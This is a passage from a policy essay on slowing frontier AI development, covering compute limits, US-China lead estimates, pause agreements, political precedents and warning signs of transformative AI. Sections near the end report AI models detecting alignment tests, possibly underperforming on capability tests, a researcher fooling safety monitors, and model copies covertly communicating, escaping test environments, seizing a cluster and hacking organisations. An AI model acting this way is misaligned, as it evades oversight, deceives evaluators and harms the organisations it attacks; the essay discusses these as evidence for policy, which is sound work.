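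A rule that limits the share of compute used for research and training also limits the jump when the rule ends. Kokotajlo thinks frontier companies now use perhaps half their compute for these purposes, and he would reduce this to 20%. Ending that rule would multiply their research compute by 2.5, whether it had lasted two years or ten, because the 20% would have grown along with the total. A limit of 5% would lead to a tenfold jump. But the 20% limit would slow AI much less than a freeze would. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that it would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

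Plan A relies on a much more drastic remedy, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China could each destroy the data centres that the other built after the deal. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. The Americans might also build their new data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese might build theirs in Canada, so that each country could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the compute they had before it. The group thinks this matters less for a slowdown in the United States alone, which could last only about a year.

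Using this power would do enormous economic damage. Kokotajlo considers that an advantage, because countries would not threaten to use the power in an ordinary trade dispute. But Forethought doubts that they would use it even against a country that broke the deal. A country that punished a violation would expect to lose its own data centres too, so the fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage enforcement. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in Plan A's 2040 the destruction would reduce its AI compute from about half that of the United States to about a tenth.

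Destroying the data centres might also not be enough. A country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly build new ones, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. If takeoff lasts two weeks, a government that spends several days confirming a violation and debating its response may act too late. Forethought suggests that AI systems could make the decision automatically, which would make the threat more believable but could turn a false alarm into an economic disaster.

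Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries might be "too chicken" to act if the danger seemed modest. He thinks that even then, the world would have gained several years of slower and more open research. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to today's race, but a deal that let fewer chips build up could provide those years too.

Forethought leans towards a deal that would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, companies would first have to build the chips, which takes time. But the ban would hold back economic growth and leave less compute for safety. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safety method that needs ten times as much compute, which a country with plenty of chips could supply.

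Better algorithms are hard to reverse and can leak to secret projects. They might also lead to models whose reasoning people cannot follow replacing models that reason in readable text. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes the general difficulty that reducing one kind of overhang increases another.

Kokotajlo would be happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, and Forethought is not certain that the ban would be safer. Forethought would start with a ban mainly because it would be easier to reverse than a build-up of chips. If the new algorithms looked too dangerous, governments could allow more data centres, although building them would take a while. If governments let the chips build up first and then found that they could not control them, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the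 world.

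## Whether early restraint uses up or builds the lead and political support

The case for waiting depends heavily on whether a slowdown now would make a later one harder. An early slowdown could use up the leading country's head start over its rivals and the willingness of voters and politicians to accept restraint. It could also increase either one.

### How far behind China is

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of where China stands.

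*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because Kimi's score stayed the same. A single reading can therefore easily be a month too high or too low. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

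Averages over several months avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in hacking ability. Earlier, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a somewhat shorter hacking gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, after a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models do worse on tests whose questions are secret than on tests whose questions are public. Their developers may have tuned them to the public tests.

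| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | American and Chinese capabilities, as a judgement | 4 to 8 months |
| Raschka | Best open and closed models, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Best open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
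| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

None of these tests measures the gap between the best unreleased models in each country, which anyone planning a slowdown would want to know. But they do make the AI Futures Project's guess look reasonable.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

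The same group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how a six-month lead can take 12 months to close.

Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both countries advance by 10 points a month, which makes the lead six months. The follower gets 8 of its 10 points from copying the leader and 2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. Once the gap is down to 30 points, copying brings only 4 points a month, and at the very end the follower has only its own 2. If G is the gap, c the monthly gain from copying when the leader stops, and a the gain from the follower's own research, catching up takes

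(G / c) × ln(1 + c/a) = (60/8) × ln 5 ≈ 12 months

Gan assumed that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. Gan chose that share to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the result does not confirm the estimate. Nobody has measured the real share.

A year may be optimistic. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so China has roughly a seventh as much. The follower in Gan's model does its own research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan's results suggest that a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the chip figures cover every use of AI, not only frontier research.

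### A lead can grow back

In Gan's model, a lead that the leader uses up by pausing often comes back, although people who talk about "burning a lead" usually assume it is gone for good. A follower that depends on copying can match the leader's pace only when it is well behind, because otherwise it has little to copy. The gap therefore opens again if the leader returns to full speed after a pause.

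The table applies Gan's constant-speed formula to the example above. The leader halts for six months and then runs at full speed for a year. The figures show how long the leader could halt at each point before the follower caught up.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Before the halt | Just after a six-month halt | After another year at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.1 months | 6.1 months | 11.2 months |
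| 50% | 8.3 months | 2.3 months | 6.4 months |
| None | 6 months | 0 | 0 |

If China depends mainly on copying, a six-month American pause in 2027 would shorten the pause available in mid-2028 by less than a month, but if China does all its own research, the lead would be permanently lost. The bottom row probably also fits competition between American companies better than competition between the United States and China, since the leading American companies do most of their own research. A careful company therefore has more reason than its government to save its lead.

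The formula leaves out the customers and researchers that a paused company might lose to its rivals, perhaps permanently. The lead also needs time to recover, so a pause that ended just before takeoff would use up almost as much of it as a pause during takeoff.

### Racing can lose the lead too

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a major government's hackers. If the companies race to build superhuman AI with such weak security, China could have the same model soon afterwards. Slower progress would give them time to improve their security first, and might leave the United States further ahead when models became dangerous. It would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil in the meantime.

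A company can also get this benefit without slowing down, by hiring more security staff while it trains its next model, and a government can require it to do so. The security argument for an early slowdown holds only if improving security takes time that extra spending cannot shorten, or if companies will not take security seriously while they race.

Better security would help with a later slowdown. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12, and reduces the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents something like tighter limits on chip exports, extends the pause to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%. These scenarios are invented, but they suggest that a country can add to its lead without speeding up its own research.

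### Rules that make one country safer and the world less safe

Slowing down unilaterally can also backfire even if the leader stays ahead. Gan adds a racing rival to the takeoff model and retests the pacing instruments. The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if the rival is ignored, but raises the danger to the world from 80% to 97% once the rival is included. Letting companies use only older models for AI research lowers the danger from the leader's AI to 68% but raises the danger to the world to 87%.

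Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff, when its models are already very dangerous. This gives the rival time to almost catch up, so for those months there are two dangerous programmes instead of one. The rival's programme is also less safe, because Gan assumes that the rival learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

A country acting alone does better if it slows down early in takeoff. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the world's risk to 29%. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers it to 41%. Both figures apply if the danger ends once the first country gets through takeoff, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. If the rival's takeoff remains dangerous after that, a slowdown by one country helps much less. The 12-month pause then lowers the world's risk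 from 99% to 94%, and the 5% limit lowers it to 86%.

### An agreement that runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither uses up its lead. Gan finds that a joint 12-month pause lowers the world's risk from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%, again assuming the danger ends with the first takeoff. But cheating becomes easier the longer the pause lasts, even if both countries have complied so far.

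During a pause in research, the leader's head start would shrink even if the gap in capability stayed the same, because both sides would keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed research on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it secretly resumed after two years, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have far more computing power. The leader would then have about half as long to notice and respond.

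Gan works out what this does to an agreement by giving each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of catching it, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This requires p, the chance of catching a cheat, to be at least 32%. With less time to catch one, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, which costs more. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

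| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation in this example lasts until month 18.9, but that date means little by itself because Gan had no evidence for the values or the cost of inspection. If inspection costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay in restarting research after catching a cheat, and at month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research. Two countries with equal compute could not start an agreement at the original inspection cost, even if one was six months behind.

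The example may also overstate the reward for cheating. A follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish takeoff first. The calculation applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a country could use it to cripple its rival.

If chips kept piling up, an early agreement could reach its limit before transformative AI was close. Plan A would have to last through a five-year pause, so it would need cheap inspection, a limit on chips or some other safeguard. But an early agreement could make inspection cheaper, because inspectors would learn on models that were not yet dangerous. In Gan's example, halving the cost of inspection adds more than a year to the agreement.

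### Pausing credit

Some people who want to wait think of political support as "pausing credit". They expect voters, investors and politicians to tolerate perhaps a few months of delay in total. If governments pause AI in 2027 and nothing useful comes of it, they may refuse to pause again in 2029, because critics could point to lost growth and no one could show that the pause had prevented a disaster.

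Others expect a first pause to make the next one easier. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and one successful pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave inspectors, laws and experienced officials in place. The AI Futures Project cites both the precedent and the know-how as reasons to begin early. One participant in the debate thought an early pause was about as likely to help a later one as to hurt it.

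### Lockdowns

Covid restrictions are the most recent case of governments stopping something important, restarting it and then having to stop it again. In YouGov's polling in Britain, more than nine in ten people supported the first lockdown in March 2020. Support fell to around seven in ten for the second that November, then recovered to about eight in ten for the third in January 2021, when deaths were rising fast.

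The damage came later, and by September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health officials' powers, according to Kaiser Health News. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 38% of Americans thought there should have been fewer restrictions where they lived, while 18% wanted more and 44% thought the level had been about right. The first use of emergency powers had not used up most people's support, but opponents had organised in response and got some of those powers removed.

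Governments did learn a great deal about making vaccines quickly. A pause in AI could likewise produce both better inspectors and stronger opposition. Most people would notice a pause much less than a lockdown, though, because they could keep using existing AI. AI companies and their investors would notice it most, and they are better organised than the parents and restaurant owners who opposed lockdowns.

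### Nuclear power

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government took the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer, parliament made the closures permanent and set closing dates for all the other reactors. Arlt and Wolling found that German opposition to nuclear power rose from 31% before the accident to 73% after it, within about a year.

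In Germany, a first pause did not use up support for a second step. But the accident had already changed people's minds, so the pause may have added little to that support. The later history should also worry anyone who wants a pause to end when it is no longer needed, because the policy continued after most Germans had stopped supporting it. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans told pollsters for the broadcaster ARD that closing them was wrong.

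American nuclear power is weaker evidence against an AI pause than opponents of a pause suppose. They see it as proof that a regulator whose job is to prevent accidents will never let a technology resume. Regulators stopped licensing reactors for about a year after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no company got permission to build a new one between 1978 and 2012. But orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. A profitable AI industry would have much more reason to resume after a pause.

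### The ozone layer and the test ban

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best precedent for starting with a modest limit. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of five chemicals called CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996. The treaty made this easy by letting the parties speed up, without a new ratification, the timetable for chemicals it already covered. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a compute cap.

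It also helped that scientists became much more certain that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and that DuPont, the largest producer, had substitutes to sell. A company that gives up training a stronger model has no substitute nearly as valuable. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but an attempt to limit other uses stalled soon afterwards, and the ban led to no wider limits for years.

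By contrast, much of the pressure for a full nuclear test ban disappeared after the partial ban of 1963. That ban moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public. Countries did not sign a full ban until 1996, and it has still not taken effect. Campaigners for an AI pause could face the same problem if a weak early measure dealt with the most visible harms but did not limit frontier training.

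In these cases, support for further limits seems to have depended more on how people saw the danger than on whether they had acted before. Support grew when the danger looked worse, as with the ozone layer and the third British lockdown, and faded when people felt safe. This makes it hard to know what the first step contributed. A few famous cases also can't show how often small first steps succeed, since people tend to forget the ones that led nowhere.

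### American voters

Most Americans polled in 2023 already supported slowing AI. Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported pausing large-scale AI development. YouGov found that 58% to 61% supported a six-month pause, as did 61% in a Sentience Institute survey. About 71% supported government regulation that would slow AI down.

This support was broad but probably shallow. Only 4% of people in the Rethink Priorities poll thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons. People can care about a risk without ranking it first, but the polls did not measure what they would give up for a pause, and supporters may change their minds if it hurts their pensions.

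The elections of November 2026 were a somewhat better test because politicians had to decide what to campaign on. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few races outside some local ones. It found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, groups favouring safety did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

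Politicians evidently did not suffer much politically for wanting to restrain AI. But Congress had not slowed anything yet, so voters had not seen the downsides of a slowdown. Most of what voters complained about would continue during a pause in training frontier models, because existing AI could still take jobs and data centres would still use electricity. If politicians presented a pause as a remedy for these problems, people could easily conclude a year later that it had failed.

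In September, three months after his administration restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Restricting access twice may make it easier to do again, but it did not persuade him to slow development when the companies asked.

### China's reply

The Chinese government reacted badly to the September calls for a slowdown. Amodei had written that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call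 to curb China's AI development*). TechRadar reported that Beijing also accused the Americans of using a "Cold War playbook".

This rejected Amodei's terms more than the idea of an agreement. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quoted Guo calling for all parties to develop AI together, openly and for everyone's benefit. Castillo and Chan also noted that President Xi had proposed a global framework for governing AI, and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wanted faster work on managing the risks. None of these statements commits China to slow down, but they leave room for talks about safety. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI on 24 September.

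Amodei's two requests are in tension. Chip restrictions lengthen the American lead, which allows a longer slowdown if the United States has to act alone. But they also give China reason to see a slowdown as a way of keeping it behind, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. An American pause with the restrictions still in place would at least show that Washington was willing to give something up. No country has yet tried such a pause, so it is unclear whether China would follow, as the AI Futures Project hopes, or use the time to catch up.

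### How much the uncertainty matters

The earlier calculation of whether to slow down now assumed a 50% chance that an unnecessary early pause would prevent a later one. On that assumption, slowing now was better if the chance that the danger was near exceeded 35%. The precedents do not support a figure as definite as 50%. If the chance of preventing a later pause is 20%, slowing too early adds 5 points of risk instead of 11, and slowing now is better if the chance that the danger is near exceeds 20%.

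A small effect in the other direction would matter even more. If an early pause made a later one five percentage points more likely, that would offset the one-point loss from a year's unnecessary delay. If the effect were any larger, slowing down early would be worthwhile even for someone sure that the danger was not near.

The evidence about the lead slightly favours early restraint if the pause is short, China depends mainly on copying, and there is time to rebuild the lead afterwards. The evidence about political support doesn't clearly favour either side, but it suggests that the kind of first step matters. Pilots that train inspectors and place little burden on the public are unlikely to use up much patience, while a long national pause without visible results could use it up quickly. A government that starts early would benefit from stating the pause's goals in writing beforehand, so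 that people can judge it by something other than whether a catastrophe happened.

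## What signs would show that transformative AI is near, and whether they would come in time

A plan to slow AI at a set threshold works only if people notice the threshold in time to act. They need an early sign that they can measure, and it should be hard for a company to hide or fake. People who disagree about AI also have to accept the sign, because otherwise they will argue about it instead of acting on it.

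Few signs are early, convincing and public. An AI that took over part of the power grid would convince nearly everyone, but much too late. A forecast can come years ahead, but anyone who dislikes it can dismiss it. Some of the best measurements come from inside AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and works out how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human testers know little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in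 two hours.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March, she thought this guess was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

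The measure became less reliable as models improved. Early in 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. In May it warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

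Two outside checks suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon measured for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), varied how the analysis treats the time humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about four months of progress either way at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold in hours can therefore be further away, or closer, than the chart suggests.

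Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish AI results on their own research work, which is messier than METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam has much less data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies.

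Models also showed weak judgement on METR's new tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that can write a week's worth of code but can't judge which experiments are worth running would speed up research but couldn't replace the researchers.

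### How much AI speeds up AI research

Task length matters mainly because it might show when AI can improve itself. Measuring how much faster a company's research has become is more direct. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

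The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

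A doubling in the pace of overall AI progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers' work by much more than two times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as fast. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

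Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Released models alone don't clearly show the faster trend either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared could explain their progress. The trend becomes clear only with the unreleased models, which voters and foreign governments can't see.

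People may be slow to recognise a sign even when they are looking for it, as Anthropic's threshold shows. The company's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called such a speed-up plausible, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the figures.

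METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that these models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in November it said that it had. If METR's suspicion is right, recognising the sign took about four months, even with a willing company, a written definition and expert evaluators.

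OpenAI's figures show more uneven progress. The company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, two months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

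### Capability indices

An index such as Epoch AI's combines many tests into one score, which makes it a convenient trigger. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could use such an index, preferably one that includes some secret tests, to decide how tightly to restrict companies' compute. A company might deliberately train its models to score badly. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs that it trained them to underperform.

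Epoch AI has found that progress has sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in these subjects because computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no index measures ability in equal units. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a point on an index can be a large improvement at one level and a small one at another. This is a serious problem for a threshold like Anthropic's, which depends on how fast models are improving. It matters less for a threshold set at a fixed score, which does not require points to be equal, though somebody still has to work out which score is dangerous.

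### Tests for dangerous abilities

Evaluators can also test models for dangerous abilities. IFP reports that current models can design working virus genomes and do much better than human virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI treated its unreleased Astra model as having reached the "critical" level of its safety policy. The company locked the model down but still intended to release it soon, and by November GPT-6 Astra was public. This didn't necessarily break OpenAI's policy, which allows work to continue once strong safeguards are in place, but reaching the policy's most serious threshold did not lead to a long pause.

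Such a test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, since it can't easily fake designing a working virus, but a capable model may still fail because testers haven't found the best way to use it or because it held back.

Behavioral tests are even less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 by the British government's AI Security Institute. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may have behaved as it would have outside a test, but a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same results.

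METR raised a similar doubt in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the tests have to improve before the models become more capable.

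Companies also use software to watch for bad behaviour by AI models during ordinary work. In early 2026 a METR researcher at Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR (2026) thought the models of that time would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only while monitors can read and understand a model's planning.

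### Serious incidents

The intrusion into Hugging Face was a warning that people could understand without reading a chart. According to Fist and Khan of IFP, copies of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared the software flaws they had found, escaped from their test environments and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster, which they used to hack several organisations.

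According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had been able to message one another for months before OpenAI noticed, and it noticed only because of the intrusion. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents. AI may have become more dangerous in the summer of 2026, but people had also started to look harder, and a count of incidents can't separate the two.

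Incidents often get people to act. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its training, and Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their companies' promises to stop at a dangerous threshold, and wrote, "That moment is here." But nobody can control when an incident happens, and it is useful as a warning only if a model is capable enough to cause trouble and people notice what it did. A more capable model might cause no visible trouble until it could no longer be stopped.

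### Forecasts

Forecasters try to see further ahead by combining these measurements. The AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, includes a simple method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the speed-up, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle guesses were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that companies would reach the Automated Coder when u was 20. This gives

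5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. If u were already 10, Cotra's rough figure for research labour as a whole, the same formula would give only about five months. The forecast depends heavily on a number that METR could estimate only with access to Anthropic's private data.

The three forecasters also used other evidence. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as they can.

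| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's finding made these forecasts out of date within three months. The team calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

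At the start of the year, the same team seemed to have overestimated how fast AI would progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the team's scenario, *AI 2027*. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, he had moved it to November 2027. His median date was therefore almost four years away in January but only 15 months away in August.

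Trends can also make progress look faster than it is. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond fitted a line to the release dates of frontier models and projected a new release roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted whether that made sense.

### There may be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that no sign would make people agree that advanced AI was near. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody did. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

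A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be warning signs before advanced AI, but none that would work like a fire alarm, because he thought people would always be able to explain them away. He also doubted that experts would know when the time was near. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903.

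The events of November 2026 fit this argument well. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project wrote that a superhuman AI researcher was likely within about a year. Eleven days later, Naam wrote that the charts behind such forecasts were badly misleading. Both had read METR's report on Anthropic, and at least for the moment, the added evidence had given each side more support for its case.

But people have responded to early signs of danger more than one might have expected in 2017. The American government took a new model offline within hours over a security concern. The chief executives of the leading companies called for slower progress, and Anthropic delayed a training run. The employees' letter worked a little like a fire alarm, because more than 1,300 people inside the industry could see that their colleagues were worried too.

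None of these responses was large. The government lifted its restrictions after 18 days, and Anthropic's delay lasted six weeks. The warning signs of 2026 have led to brief stops but have not yet persuaded people that they need a long one. A worse incident might persuade them, but it would be unwise to count on one that does so and is still mild enough to recover from.

### What a year's delay would mean

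Suppose a sign appears on the day AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The company and its evaluators need four months to agree that the sign is real, as Anthropic may have needed in 2026. Congress then takes eight months to pass a law, as it did after Enron collapsed, so the slowdown starts a year after the sign appears.

Twelve months into Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI has covered only about 29% of the distance to beating top human experts. An official who expected steady progress would think the rest would take another 29 months. It would take only six, because progress speeds up and half of the gain comes in about the last three months.

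The table shows what happens if the sign appears at other times and the response always takes a year. The last column uses Gan's main scenario, with a 12-month pause starting when the response is ready. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%.

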